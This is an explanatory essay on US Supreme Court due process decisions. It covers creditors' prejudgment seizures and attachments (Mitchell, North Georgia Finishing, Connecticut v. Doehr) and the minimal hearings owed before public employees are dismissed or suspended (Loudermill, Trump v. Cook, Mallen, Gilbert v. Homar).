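Mitchell could also have recovered the goods by posting his own bond. Louisiana set the bond at 125 percent of the debt or of the value of the goods, whichever was less, so his would have been about $718 at most.

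White then set out the creditor's stake, much as he had in his *Fuentes* dissent. Grant had a vendor's lien, a legal claim on the goods that secured the unpaid price. The lien was losing value as Mitchell used the appliances without paying. Under Louisiana law it would also disappear if he transferred them, and a dishonest buyer might do that if given advance notice. White added that Grant's bond protected Mitchell if Grant was wrong, but Grant had no such protection if Mitchell kept the goods and then lost the case. Mitchell would be without a refrigerator for a while, but he still had his income.

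White also thought a judge could decide the issues fairly reliably from documents. The contract and the payment record would usually show whether there was a debt, a lien and a default. By contrast, the US Supreme Court later stressed in *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991) that a judge can't easily determine from papers who was to blame for a fistfight.

Stewart, dissenting with Douglas, Brennan and Justice Thurgood Marshall, considered the case identical to *Fuentes*. He thought a judge who hears only from the creditor can do little more than check that the form is filled out correctly. White said Florida's test of whether the buyer was "wrongfully" holding the goods was harder to decide on paper than Louisiana's. Stewart replied that both tests depended on whether the buyer had defaulted, as White had written two years earlier.

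The transcript supports Stewart on the value of the judge's approval. Grant had sworn that it had reason to believe Mitchell would dispose of the goods, but a justice pointed out that this statement was preprinted on the form, and O'Sullivan conceded that it was "just a form". Hobbs added that a higher court could order a judge to issue the writ if the papers looked correct. White read Louisiana's decisions as giving the judge a real duty to evaluate the facts, but even a conscientious judge could not have known about a defence that only Mitchell could raise.

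The prompt hearing is a more convincing safeguard. Mitchell waited almost a month to challenge the seizure, and the court heard him 11 days later. The lawyers disagreed about whether he could have argued at that hearing that he had paid. White accepted that Grant had to prove the default there, and the decision makes much more sense if he was right. A buyer with a receipt could then expect to get his refrigerator back in a week or two, whereas Fuentes had to wait for a trial.

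It is less clear how much of *Fuentes* survived. White distinguished the case rather than overruling it, but Powell wrote in a separate opinion that the Court had overruled it in part. Stewart said the Court had overruled it entirely, for no better reason than a change in membership. The new majority consisted of the three *Fuentes* dissenters and the two justices who had not taken part in that case. Berger wrote in *Due Process and Prejudgment Creditors' Remedies* that, to many observers, the revolution in creditors' remedies seemed to have ended, and courts would have to judge each kind of seizure separately.

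White justified some of his caution by noting that researchers had not worked out how prior hearings would affect the price of credit. Stewart replied that courts had applied *Fuentes* for two years and nobody had shown the Court any evidence of harm to the credit market. Both were right that evidence was lacking, but they disagreed about who should have to produce it.

### A company's bank account

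On Friday 20 August 1971 a company called Di-Chem sued North Georgia Finishing for $51,279.17 that it said it was owed for goods. The same day it had a court clerk garnish, or freeze, North Georgia's account at the First National Bank of Dalton. Di-Chem's president had sworn to the amount and stated that he had "reason to apprehend the loss" of some or all of it, but did not explain why. On Monday North Georgia posted a bond that guaranteed payment if it lost, and a judge released the account. North Georgia then challenged the garnishment as unconstitutional.

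Georgia's highest court upheld the garnishment because it read *Sniadach* as an exception for wage earners. The US Supreme Court reversed in *North Georgia Finishing, Inc. v. Di-Chem, Inc.* (1975). White wrote for the majority that a bank account is "surely a form of property" and that Georgia had provided none of the safeguards that had led the Court to uphold Louisiana's law. A clerk could issue the writ on the unsupported claim of a lawyer with no first-hand knowledge of the facts. The debtor had no right to an early hearing and apparently could not contest the freeze without first posting a bond. Stewart, who had said *Fuentes* was no longer good law, joined the majority and wrote that it seemed to have survived after all.

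Di-Chem argued that the earlier cases protected consumers, who sign contracts they cannot negotiate and may suffer badly without household goods. The two companies had equal bargaining power, and Di-Chem had posted a bond for double the debt to cover any loss. White accepted that a family without its appliances is more likely to suffer irreparable harm than a company without its bank account. But he thought the risk to the company was serious enough to require some protection against mistakes. He refused to distinguish "among different kinds of property" and cited the pages of *Fuentes* where Stewart had refused to separate necessities from other goods.

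A corporation can therefore rely on these cases to protect its business assets. White did not discuss whether due process covers corporations. He also gave no examples of the harm a frozen account can do, but a company that can't pay its staff or suppliers may lose them, and a bond that pays out after the trial may not bring them back. As in *Sniadach*, the Court looked at what the procedure allowed. It cannot have been relying on any actual disaster, because North Georgia regained its account over a weekend.

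Blackmun, dissenting, said that North Georgia was "no wage earner" and that this was a routine commercial dispute in which the debtor had freed its money by posting a single bond. He also thought the 4–3 decision in *Fuentes* should not have carried much weight after *Mitchell*. His first point is fair for North Georgia but weaker for a company that cannot raise a bond, and a company is less likely to get one while its cash is frozen.

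The majority in *North Georgia* objected that Georgia had provided neither notice nor an early hearing, and that no judge had taken part. It did not decide whether Di-Chem should have had to notify North Georgia before the freeze, or whether a judge's approval and a prompt hearing afterwards would have been enough. Powell, who agreed only with the result, thought that notice beforehand would defeat the purpose of the freeze, because a debtor can empty a bank account almost immediately. He would have accepted a clerk's order if the creditor gave real reasons for fearing that the money would be lost and a judge held a hearing soon afterwards. He thought Di-Chem might have had good reasons, since North Georgia's remaining assets in the state were already pledged to other creditors.

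This case is hard to treat like *Mitchell*, however, because Grant had a lien on the appliances it wanted seized, and they were wearing out. Di-Chem had no prior claim to the bank account, and the owner's use of the money for something else does not reduce its value as security. Only the danger that the money would disappear could justify freezing it so early, and Georgia did not require Di-Chem to produce any evidence of that danger.

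Companies can also lose this protection more easily than consumers. The waiver that the Court enforced shortly before *Fuentes* was between two corporations, and a company with lawyers will find it hard to claim that it did not understand what it signed. The prospect of serious commercial loss also does not guarantee a prior hearing when the government acts to protect the public. White recalled in *Mitchell* that, in the mislabelled vitamins case from Brennan's footnote, the Court had conceded that the seizures might irreparably damage a business but had still let officials act first.

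## Why was a judge's approval not enough to tie up a man's home?

After *Mitchell*, state lawmakers could reasonably think that a seizure was constitutional if a judge approved it first and the owner could get a hearing soon afterwards. Connecticut's law on attaching land met both conditions. An attachment is a court-ordered claim on a defendant's property, made before trial so that the plaintiff has something to collect from if he wins. The owner can keep living on attached land, but any buyer or lender who checks the land records will find the claim.

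### A fistfight and a house

On 15 March 1988 John DiGiovanni asked a Connecticut court to attach Brian Doehr's home in Meriden for $75,000. He was about to sue Doehr for assault and battery over a fight two days earlier. The lawsuit did not involve the house, and DiGiovanni had no claim to it. *Connecticut v. Doehr*, the US Supreme Court's decision in the case, summarises his affidavit, or sworn statement, which had five one-sentence paragraphs. He swore that the facts in his draft complaint were true, that Doehr had assaulted him "willfully, wantonly and maliciously", that the assault had broken his left wrist and bruised his right eye, and that he had paid for medical care. He ended with his opinion that these facts showed probable cause.

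Two days later a judge agreed and ordered the attachment ex parte, meaning he had heard only from DiGiovanni. Doehr learned of the order only after the sheriff carried it out on 21 March. The notice told him he could ask for a hearing, but he sued in federal court instead, arguing that Connecticut should have heard him first.

Connecticut plaintiffs routinely attached property before they sued. In the transcript of the US Supreme Court's *Connecticut and John F. DiGiovanni v. Brian K. Doehr* (1991), Doehr's lawyer, Joanne Faulkner, said this had been happening to 300 to 400 properties a week, a figure she took from the state attorney general. The state's lawyer, Henry Cohn, conceded that nothing in the affidavit explained the amount of the $75,000 attachment. The draft complaint asked for $15,000, though Connecticut only required plaintiffs to state a minimum.

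A federal trial court upheld the law, an appeals court reversed 2–1, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed that Connecticut had violated due process. White, who had written *Mitchell*, wrote the main opinion.

White first had to adapt the *Mathews* test. In *Mathews* the government was ending its own payments, so the third factor was the government's interest. In *Doehr* the state was helping one private party against another, and extra procedure would mainly burden the party who wanted the attachment. White therefore made that party's interest the main part of the third factor. The government's interest in offering the remedy and avoiding the cost of more hearings became secondary. The other two factors stayed the same.

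### What Doehr lost while living in his house

White listed several ways an attachment can harm an owner even if he never has to move out. It clouds the title, so a buyer can't be sure of getting the house free of someone else's claim. It also damages the owner's credit rating and makes it harder to borrow against the house. For example, an owner who owes $60,000 on a $150,000 house has $90,000 in equity to borrow against. After a $75,000 attachment, a cautious lender would count only $15,000.

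An attachment can also put a mortgage in default. Some mortgages have an "insecurity clause", which lets the lender declare a default if it has reason to worry about its security, even if the borrower has made every payment. McClellan (2019), in *An Eighteenth-Century Statute Meets Twenty-First Century Procedural Due Process*, imagines a driver in Tennessee who has a minor collision and, months later, comes home from a holiday to find that the bank wants the whole mortgage repaid because the other driver has attached the house.

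Connecticut replied that this was still much less than losing wages or furniture. White agreed, but held that due process also covers temporary and partial impairments of property.

Judge Newman, dissenting in the appeals court in *Pinsky v. Duncan*, made the best argument for the other side. He accepted that an attachment was a deprivation but thought it so slight that Connecticut's procedure was enough. An owner who did not plan to sell or borrow before the later hearing would lose nothing, and one who did could offer a bond in place of the house. Nothing in the record suggested that Doehr planned to do either.

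Newman was right to focus on the time between the attachment and the later hearing, because that was all a prior hearing could save an owner whose home was wrongly attached. If DiGiovanni could show probable cause, the attachment would stay in place whenever the hearing was held. The lawyers disagreed about how long the wait was. Faulkner said a court rule had stopped Doehr from filing any motion for a month, while Cohn said Doehr could have had a hearing in a week or two. White assumed that the hearing would be prompt. Some harm can remain even after a prompt hearing, because a buyer who has gone elsewhere may not come back. As in the earlier debt cases, the Court judged the procedure by what it could do to owners in general, without requiring proof that Doehr himself had lost a sale.

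Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the result but wrote separately, joined by Blackmun, to point out how new it was. In all the earlier cases the debtor had lost the use of the property. Judges had long regarded attachments of land as unremarkable, and in *Black Watch Farms, Inc. v. Dick* (1971) a federal court in Connecticut had said they were not "unduly harsh". Rehnquist still thought the loss was significant, because land records are so thorough that a creditor can greatly reduce what a house is worth to its owner without taking possession of it.

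### What a judge can learn from one side

The Connecticut judge was supposed to look for probable cause, but the parties disagreed about what that meant. The state first said that the plaintiff had to be likely to win. DiGiovanni said that the plaintiff only had to believe in good faith that he would win. At argument the state retreated to a standard in between, under which the complaint had to be able to survive a motion to dismiss. A complaint meets that standard if its allegations, assuming they are true, would make a valid claim.

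White did not choose between these readings, because the law failed under all of them. Under either weaker reading, a plaintiff could tie up a house with a claim that no jury would accept. The strongest reading rightly required the judge to assess whether the plaintiff was likely to win, but the judge had no means of doing so.

Under questioning at argument, Cohn conceded that the judge took the plaintiff's statements as true without trying to find out whether he was lying. One justice, whom the transcript does not name, concluded that the judge was really deciding whether it was likely "that if he isn't a liar he'll win". Cohn pointed out that the judge had also read the draft complaint, which contained the further allegation that Doehr had used his fists.

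A longer affidavit would not have helped much. Suppose Doehr had said that DiGiovanni swung first and broke his wrist when he fell. That story is as coherent as DiGiovanni's and fits the same X-ray. A judge who has read only DiGiovanni's account can check that it makes sense and would make Doehr liable if true, but however careful he is, he can't tell whether it is true. Pratt had made the same point in the appeals court's main opinion, *Pinsky v. Duncan* (1990), writing that a detailed affidavit is little use if the other side is certain to dispute the facts in it. When a justice asked Faulkner whether Doehr would still have needed a hearing if 20 bishops had sworn to the affidavit, she said yes.

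Debts are different because, as White had argued in *Mitchell*, a judge can usually decide most of the dispute from the contract and the payment record. He used this difference to explain why *Mitchell* did not justify upholding Connecticut's law.

Whether a judge can decide a claim on paper depends on the fact in dispute, and the claim's legal label is only a rough guide to that. In *Shaumyan v. O'Neill*, which involved the same Connecticut law, a contractor had attached a couple's home because they would not pay for repairs they thought were bad. It was a contract case, but an invoice can't show whether the work was good. The trial court had upheld the law as applied to the couple, and after *Doehr* the appeals court sent the case back for another look, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Shaumyan v. O'Neill* (1992). *Doehr* did not entirely end the law,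 according to the introduction to the case in an online casebook, H2O's *Shaumyan v. O'Neill*. White had struck the law down only as applied to a case like Doehr's. By the same reasoning, some injury claims should be easier to judge on paper than a quarrel over repairs, for instance when the defendant has signed a statement admitting fault.

Connecticut also relied on the safeguards available after the attachment, including a hearing, an appeal and double damages for anyone sued without probable cause. White answered that a later hearing could lift the attachment but could not undo the effects it had already had. Faulkner added that Connecticut's courts let plaintiffs repair a weak affidavit at the later hearing. If so, plaintiffs had little reason to write a careful one at the start, when the judge was relying on it most.

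### No sign that Doehr would sell

The Court also had to weigh DiGiovanni's interest, which was making sure that Doehr could pay if he lost. White considered this interest minimal because DiGiovanni had not alleged that Doehr was about to sell the house, borrow against it or do anything else to put it out of reach. A "properly supported claim" of that kind, White wrote, would have been an exigency that allowed the court to attach the house before hearing Doehr. DiGiovanni might have sworn, for example, that Doehr had drawn up a deed giving the house to his brother.

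Connecticut's law already listed dangers like this, including hiding assets and disposing of them to cheat creditors. A plaintiff had to show one of them, or another listed ground such as insolvency, to attach a bank account without a hearing, but not to attach land. This was odd, because land is the one kind of property a defendant can't carry off.

DiGiovanni's case would also have been stronger if he had already had a claim on the house. Rehnquist stressed that the ruling did not threaten mechanics' liens, which secure payment for builders who have put labour and materials into a property and can't remove them. He also distinguished the *lis pendens*, a notice in the land records of a pending lawsuit over the property itself. Faulkner accepted that both could take effect before a hearing.

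The state's interest added little. White said that Connecticut could not complain about the burden of prior hearings when it already claimed to offer immediate ones afterwards. His argument was incomplete, because the state held later hearings only for owners who asked, and at 300 attachments a week, hearing every case first could be much more work. New York City had made the same argument about workload in defending its welfare procedures. But Connecticut already required prior hearings in some cases. Faulkner pointed out that a defendant could attach the plaintiff's property only after notice and a hearing.

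### What other states did

White supported his conclusion with a survey of state attachment laws.

| What the law required before an attachment | States |
|---|---|
| Extraordinary circumstances, with a hearing afterwards | 27, plus the District of Columbia |
| A prior hearing, unless there were extraordinary circumstances | 10 |
| Extraordinary circumstances and a prior hearing, unless the need was even more pressing | 6 |
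| A prior hearing in every case | 3 |
| Neither, for some kinds of case | 3 (Connecticut, Rhode Island and Washington) |
| No attachment law in force | 1 (Pennsylvania) |

Even the two states that resembled Connecticut were stricter. Washington required a bond, and Rhode Island limited the practice to equitable claims, meaning claims for remedies other than ordinary damages. Older law was also stricter. Courts had long attached property without a hearing, but usually only for creditors, and only when the debtor had done or threatened something that put payment at risk.

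The survey shows that Connecticut was unusual, but it probably makes the other states look more careful than they were. Rehnquist noted that some states treated a defendant's living out of state as an exigency. McClellan objects that Tennessee allowed attachment just because the defendant lived out of state or the sheriff could not find him, neither of which shows that he is hiding anything. White warned, however, that he was not declaring the other states' laws valid.

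The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later gave the survey more weight than that in *McLaughlin v. Weathers* (1999). A Tennessee landlord had attached $3,000 that a court clerk was holding for his former tenants under a settlement. He swore that they were absconding, citing their use of a mail drop and an electricity account in a child's name. A state judge lifted the attachment after ten weeks. The Sixth Circuit still upheld Tennessee's law, and it cited White's survey to show how much that law differed from Connecticut's. McClellan argues that the court failed to weigh the three factors, as it should have. She is right, because White wrote the test for attachments and similar remedies generally. Tennessee did require a bond and a stated ground, which Connecticut had not, but requiring a stated ground doesn't protect a defendant if a judge will accept evidence as thin as the landlord's.

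### The bond

Only four justices, White, Marshall, John Paul Stevens and Sandra Day O'Connor, said that due process generally also requires the plaintiff to post a bond. They pointed out that even a full hearing at the start of a case gives only an educated guess about who will win. Faulkner had said that a lawsuit like DiGiovanni's took four to seven years to reach trial. An owner could lose the early hearing, live with the attachment all that time and then win at trial. A bond would give him money to collect if that happened.

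Double damages were a poor substitute for a hearing before the attachment. The owner had to wait until the lawsuit ended, and he lost the claim if he settled, even if the attachment had pushed him to settle. A plaintiff could escape liability by showing that a lawyer had advised him he had probable cause, even if the advice was wrong. The plaintiff might also have no money to pay the damages. Relief could also be slow. Eight years after the attachment, Doehr was still litigating over damages and legal fees in the Second Circuit's *Pinsky v. Duncan* (1996).

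The four justices also rejected a bond as a substitute for the hearing. States usually base the bond on the size of the plaintiff's claim rather than the harm the attachment might do to the owner. Money paid years later also can't restore a lost chance to sell the home or get a loan that a parent needed for a child's education.

Rehnquist thought the four should have waited for a case that raised the question. He wrote that requiring "a bond" means little until someone decides how large it must be and whether a losing plaintiff must pay even if he acted in good faith. He worried that title insurers, who can't safely ignore what the justices say in passing, would treat the discussion as law. Justice Antonin Scalia did not join the discussion either. He wrote briefly that the Mathews test applied because this kind of attachment was unknown at common law, and that Connecticut's law failed the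 test. Newman had gone further in the appeals court, arguing that due process governs how the state takes property and does not guarantee compensation when the state makes a mistake.

*Doehr* therefore settled the need for a hearing but left open whether a plaintiff must also post a bond. Forty-two states already required a bond, so the question mattered less than it might have. But the four justices did not discuss the possibility that a plaintiff with a good claim may be too poor to post one.

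Connecticut's legislature later adopted a compromise. In 1991 it set a limit of seven business days for the later hearing, and from 1994 it removed the special rule for land, according to the history printed with the Connecticut General Statutes' *Allowance of prejudgment remedy without hearing* (2026). A plaintiff must now normally serve the papers at least four days before a hearing, where the judge considers any defences and whether insurance would cover the claim. Under the Connecticut General Statutes, the owner can ask the judge to order the plaintiff to post a bond, and the judge can reduce or waive it if the plaintiff can't afford one.

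### If the house had been for sale

If Doehr had put the house on the market a month before the fight and had just accepted an offer, the attachment would do him definite harm, since the buyer might well pull out. Newman could no longer say that Doehr had lost nothing. The fight would be just as hard to judge from one side's account, but DiGiovanni would have a better reason to hurry, because cash from a sale is much easier to hide or spend than a house.

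White's opinion does not settle whether listing the house for sale would be an exigency. He mentioned a defendant "about to transfer or encumber his real estate", which describes anyone with a signed contract of sale. But he was concerned with acts that would leave nothing to satisfy a judgment, and a man who sells at the market price and banks the money is no poorer. The listing would be easy to prove, but it would not show that the owner meant to avoid paying DiGiovanni, especially since it came before the fight.

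State law is often stricter about this. Connecticut now requires a reasonable likelihood of fraud or another listed danger, such as moving property out of the state. In New York, selling property is not enough to justify attachment, even with some suspicion of fraud, according to New York Appellate Digest's *The Criteria for the Harsh Remedy of Attachment Were Not Met*.

There would usually be time for a hearing anyway, because house sales tend to take weeks and Connecticut's ordinary procedure needs only four days' notice. If DiGiovanni had grounds to fear that a warning would prompt Doehr to sign the house over to a relative, he could ask for a temporary restraining order to stop any transfer until the hearing. The order would also restrict Doehr before he had been heard, but only for days. If DiGiovanni then showed probable cause, the judge could let the sale go ahead and have the money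 held in escrow, an account neither side can draw on. Shipman & Goodwin (2003), a law firm, gives this as an example of the substitutions Connecticut courts commonly allow.

An ordinary sale is therefore a weak reason to skip the hearing, though it is a reason to hold it quickly. Skipping it would be easier to justify if Doehr had listed the house the morning after the fight, at half its value, for a cash sale that week. DiGiovanni could prove those facts with the listing and the contract, so a judge could assess the danger of a sale from DiGiovanni's papers alone much better than he could assess the fight. The judge could then attach the house at once, and Doehr could contest the attachment at a prompt hearing afterwards.

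## How little of a hearing will do before a public employee is dismissed?

In *Goldberg*, Brennan had named the dismissed public employee among the people who could usually wait for a hearing. Fifteen years later, in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that many public employees must get a hearing before being dismissed. But this hearing was far smaller than the near-trial the Court had required for welfare recipients, and a short exchange of letters could be enough.

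### A guard and a mechanic

The Cleveland Board of Education hired James Loudermill as a security guard in 1979. He had written on his application that he had no felony convictions. Eleven months later, a routine check of his records turned up a 1968 conviction for grand larceny. On 3 November 1980 the board's business manager sent him a letter dismissing him for dishonesty, without having given him a chance to explain. Loudermill later said he had thought the conviction was for a misdemeanour, not a felony, which was plausible because his sentence had been only a fine and a suspended six-month jail term.

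Ohio let him appeal to the city's Civil Service Commission. A referee heard the appeal in January 1981 and recommended giving him his job back, but in July the full commission upheld the dismissal. His lawyers learned of the written decision in late August, nine months after he appealed.

Richard Donnelly repaired buses for the school board in Parma, Ohio. The board dismissed him in August 1977 because he had failed an eye test and had not retaken it, though he could have. The test was for driving school buses, not repairing them. After a long argument over whether he had appealed in time, the commission ordered the board to reinstate him without pay for the months he had missed.

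Both men sued in federal court, complaining that they'd had no chance to respond before they lost their jobs. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the Constitution entitled them to one.

### The bitter with the sweet

Ohio law let civil servants like these keep their jobs "during good behavior and efficient service". An employer could dismiss them only for reasons such as incompetence, dishonesty or neglect of duty. They therefore had the kind of claim to their jobs that Roth had lacked.

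The Parma board replied that the same section of the statute also set out how to dismiss someone. The employer gave written reasons, and the employee could then appeal. The board had done what the statute required. It argued that Ohio had given Donnelly a job he could lose through this procedure, rather than one he could lose only for good cause, so a court that added more procedure would be giving him more property than Ohio had.

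Rehnquist had made the same argument in *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974), which concerned a dismissed federal employee. He wrote that someone who relies on such a statute "must take the bitter with the sweet". Two justices joined him and six disagreed. Writing for the majority in *Loudermill*, White rejected the theory outright. If the statute that creates a property right could also settle what procedure is fair, the government would satisfy due process by obeying its own statute. A legislature could promise that employees would be dismissed only for dishonesty, and then make a supervisor's suspicion conclusive proof of it. Ohio did not have to give its employees job security, but once it had, the Constitution determined how much procedure it had to provide before dismissing them.

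Rehnquist, the only justice who would have ruled against the two men, answered that Ohio had granted the job security and limited it "in one legislative breath". The Court had said in *Roth* that state law both creates property interests and defines their dimensions, and Rehnquist accused the majority of relying only on the parts of the statute it liked. He had a point about *Roth*, and White never fully explained why the permitted reasons for dismissal help define the property while the method of proving them does not. But Rehnquist's approach would leave very little due process protection for property created by statute. Under it, New York could have defeated the recipients in *Goldberg* just by writing its inadequate review procedure into its welfare law.

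The Cleveland board argued instead that Loudermill had no claim to a job he had obtained by lying. White replied that the board had not raised this argument in the lower courts and that it assumed Loudermill had lied, which he denied. In any case, Loudermill had held the job, and an employer can't avoid a hearing by turning its reason for firing someone into a reason why it should never have hired him.

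### What the employer owes

White then applied the Mathews test. Losing a livelihood is a severe loss, and although a dismissed worker can look for another job, the search takes time and he has to explain why he left the last one. The government wants to remove bad employees quickly and without much paperwork, but the hearing White had in mind would add little delay or paperwork. The employer also gets some value from waiting. Black had complained in *Goldberg* that the city could never recover its payments, but a mechanic who stays on the payroll for another week repairs buses in return.

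The remaining factor was the risk of error. Dismissals often involve disputed facts, and an employer who has heard only its own side may get them wrong. White thought a response was also valuable when the facts were clear. Everyone agreed that Loudermill had a felony conviction and that his form was inaccurate. The open questions were whether he had lied, and whether a false answer justified dismissing a guard whose work the board accepted was fully satisfactory. The board was allowed to dismiss him but didn't have to, and White wrote that the only meaningful chance to appeal to that kind of discretion is likely to come before the dismissal takes effect. Settling for a reprimand is harder after a dismissal, because the employer has to admit a mistake and may have to displace the man's replacement.

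White limited this point. People with no claim to a benefit don't gain a right to a hearing just because an official has discretion over it, and nobody can demand a hearing to ask for an exception to the law.

Before dismissing an employee who has this kind of job security, the employer must tell him the charge, explain the evidence for it and let him give his side. Both the notice and the response can be oral or written. White called this "an initial check against mistaken decisions". The employer has to determine whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that the charges are true and justify dismissal, but it does not have to establish that dismissal is right. Had the Parma board written to Donnelly about the eye test, he could have replied in one line that his job was to repair buses, not drive them.

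A brief hearing before dismissal was enough because Ohio offered a full hearing and court review afterwards. The later hearing could settle the dispute, so the earlier one only had to catch mistakes that a brief reply would expose. Justice White said that the ruling rested partly on these later procedures, which implies that an employer offering less afterwards would have to offer more at the start. A hearing this brief can be held in a day or two, so an employer, or an agency dealing with an AI developer, would need a strong reason to say that it had no time for one.

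Rehnquist found the result "quite unobjectionable" but thought the balancing method would not help predict the next case. It had required something like a trial in *Goldberg*, but nothing beyond what the disability programme already offered in *Mathews*, where the Court had pointed out that a disabled worker could turn to welfare. Rehnquist complained that the Court did not now suggest the same to a dismissed guard, and he suspected "a thumb on the scale". White did mention welfare, but only to argue that the government has an interest in not pushing its own employees onto it by mistake. Rehnquist was right that nobody could have derived these three procedures from the three factors. But *Mathews* and *Loudermill* are closer than he allowed, because Loudermill won roughly what Eldridge had already had in his exchange of letters with the agency.

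### A post on social media

The Supreme Court described a very similar minimum in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Lisa Cook was a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the law allowed the president to remove her only "for cause". On 20 August 2025 a housing official published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. Within half an hour President Donald Trump posted on social media that she "must resign, now!!!", with a link to a news article about the letter. Five days later he sent her a letter dismissing her.

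The government argued that the post had given Cook notice and an opportunity to respond. The Court disagreed, 5–4, and left in place an order that kept her in office while the lawsuit continued. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that she should have had some explanation of the evidence, some way to respond and a deadline. The post had not set out a clear charge or suggested that anyone wanted her reply. Roberts saw no reason to require more than a written exchange.

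He based this on the Federal Reserve Act and did not decide whether due process also required it. Two appeals judges had thought Cook would probably succeed on the due process claim too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, argued that a public office is not the property of the person who holds it. If he is right, *Loudermill* would protect school guards but not senior officials. The majority left that question open.

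### Nine months without pay

Marshall agreed in *Loudermill* that the two men should have had a chance to respond, but he thought this was not enough when witnesses disagree. In those cases, he would have let employees call witnesses and cross-examine the employer's before their wages stopped. He noted that during a long appeal, other employers may not want to hire someone who faces such a charge or who may return to his old job if he wins. Many states refuse unemployment benefits to people dismissed for misconduct, and a family may have to spend its savings and sell its possessions before it qualifies for welfare. Even an employee who wins may not recover his lost wages. Donnelly got his job back without back pay.

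Brennan thought the majority had not ruled out Marshall's view, because neither man's case depended on conflicting testimony. If an employee says that a record is false or that his accuser is lying, the employer may not be able to judge from a bare denial whether there are reasonable grounds for the charge. The employee may need to produce other records or confront the accuser.

The majority rejected Loudermill's claim that he had waited too long for a decision. White wrote that a delay becomes unconstitutional at some point, but that nine months is not automatically too long and Loudermill had objected only to the length of the delay. Brennan would have sent the question back to the trial court. Ohio's statute called for a hearing within 30 days, but Loudermill waited two and a half months for his, then six and a half more for the written decision. The commission had apparently overruled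 the referee without taking new evidence. Brennan listed the time limits in other states and found none that allowed so long a delay.

Brennan had the better argument. The trial court had dismissed the lawsuit before the commission had to answer it, so Loudermill never had a chance to find out why his appeal took so long. The Court's ruling also fits awkwardly with White's reason for keeping the first hearing brief. If employees get only a brief hearing because a full one will follow, they need the full one soon. Marshall said he might have accepted the brief hearing if the final decision on the firing had to come within a few days.

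### Sent home on full pay

Some employees may be too dangerous to keep at work even for the few days that a brief hearing takes. White wrote that an employer who sees a significant hazard "can avoid the problem by suspending with pay". A school that suspects a bus driver of drinking can take him off his route immediately to protect the children, and keep paying him until it hears his side.

Paid suspension works because the danger comes from the driver's presence at work, while the loss that calls for a prior hearing is mainly the loss of his income. The employer can remove the danger and keep paying him. New York City couldn't do this with its welfare recipients, because the payments were what it wanted to stop. Paid suspension still does some harm, since colleagues will notice that someone has been sent home, but it leaves much less to repair if the suspicion proves false.

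White saw no emergency in either case before him. The Cleveland board said it was distressed to discover that it employed a felon as a guard. But it had dismissed Loudermill for his answer on the form, and an Ohio rule barred employers from punishing employees for conduct, including crimes, more than two years old.

Rehnquist objected that paid suspension ignores the public's interest in its own money. The expense is real but should be small when the hearing is so brief. As Marshall pointed out in discussing delay, an employer that must keep paying until it decides also has a reason to decide quickly.

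### The indicted banker

The Court soon allowed suspensions without a prior hearing when someone other than the employer or regulator had already found grounds for suspicion. In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), a federal grand jury had indicted the president of a small Iowa bank on 10 December 1986 for making false statements to his bank and to the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits. On 20 January 1987 the FDIC suspended him without first giving him a hearing. A federal statute allowed this when a bank officer was charged with a serious crime of dishonesty and his continued service might threaten depositors or public confidence in the bank.

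Mallen accepted that the FDIC could suspend him before a hearing, and the justices unanimously agreed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the government may postpone a hearing in limited cases that demand prompt action, if it has an important interest and a "substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless". The indictment provided that assurance because a body outside the FDIC had found probable cause that Mallen had committed a felony.

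A grand jury hears only the prosecution, so its finding has some of the weakness that the Court later identified in *Doehr*. But the indictment was both evidence of Mallen's guilt and, as Stevens noted, an objective fact likely to make the public doubt how the bank was being run. Depositors may take their money out of a bank whose president is awaiting trial, even if he is innocent. A prior hearing could not have undone the indictment. In *Doehr*, by contrast, the only reason to attach the house was that DiGiovanni might win his lawsuit, and the judge could not assess his chances by hearing only one side.

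The evidence of urgency was weaker. The FDIC waited 41 days after the indictment before it suspended Mallen, long enough to send him a letter and get a reply. It had also held extensive hearings that autumn on whether to remove or suspend him under another part of the statute, but the judge had withdrawn before deciding. The Court did not need to examine any of this because Mallen did not ask for a prior hearing. Congress later widened the statute, and according to the FDIC, banking agencies can now rely on a threat that an officer posed at the time of his misconduct, without proving that he may pose one in the future. If that threat is already over, it gives the agency little reason to skip a hearing.

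Mallen's main complaint was about the process after his suspension. Congress had originally provided no hearing at any stage. In 1978, after a court ruled for another suspended banker in *Feinberg v. FDIC*, it added a hearing after suspension. An officer could have that hearing within 30 days of asking for it and a decision within 60 days after that. The Supreme Court held that even the full 90 days would usually be acceptable. The Court reasoned that a rushed agency might resolve its doubts by leaving the suspension in place, that the indictment had already done most of the damage to Mallen's reputation, and that a mistake was unlikely. The suspension would end sooner if he was acquitted.

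Stevens distinguished *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), in which New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days because one of his horses had raced with a drug in its system. The Court had allowed the state to suspend him before a hearing but required a prompt one afterwards, because otherwise he might serve the whole penalty before the state had to prove anything.

### The arrested policeman

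In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to a public employee suspended without pay. On 26 August 1992, the Pennsylvania state police arrested Richard Homar, a police officer at East Stroudsburg University, during a drug raid on a friend's home. They charged him the same day with marijuana offences, including a felony. The university suspended him immediately.

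An appeals court ruled for Homar because it took White's remark about suspending "with pay" to mean that an employer must always hold some kind of hearing before an unpaid suspension. Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, replied that White had described one way to deal with a hazard and had not ruled out others. He did not think the Constitution entitled someone charged with a felony to paid leave.

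Scalia gave three main reasons why the hearing could wait. The loss was temporary and, if a hearing followed promptly, small compared with dismissal. The university had a strong interest in public confidence in its police. An independent party had already found probable cause to arrest and charge Homar, so a prior hearing was not needed to establish reasonable grounds for suspending him. Homar answered that the university could have chosen not to suspend him, and that he should have had a chance to persuade it. Scalia thought he could do that just as well later, because an employer can still reinstate a suspended employee and will know more about the arrest after a few days.

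The charges against Homar had received less independent review than those in *Mallen*. No grand jury had considered the evidence, and the police force that filed the charges, though independent of the university, was the same one that had arrested him. Scalia acknowledged that an indictment gives more reason to believe someone guilty, but thought an arrest and a formal charge were enough to justify a temporary suspension.

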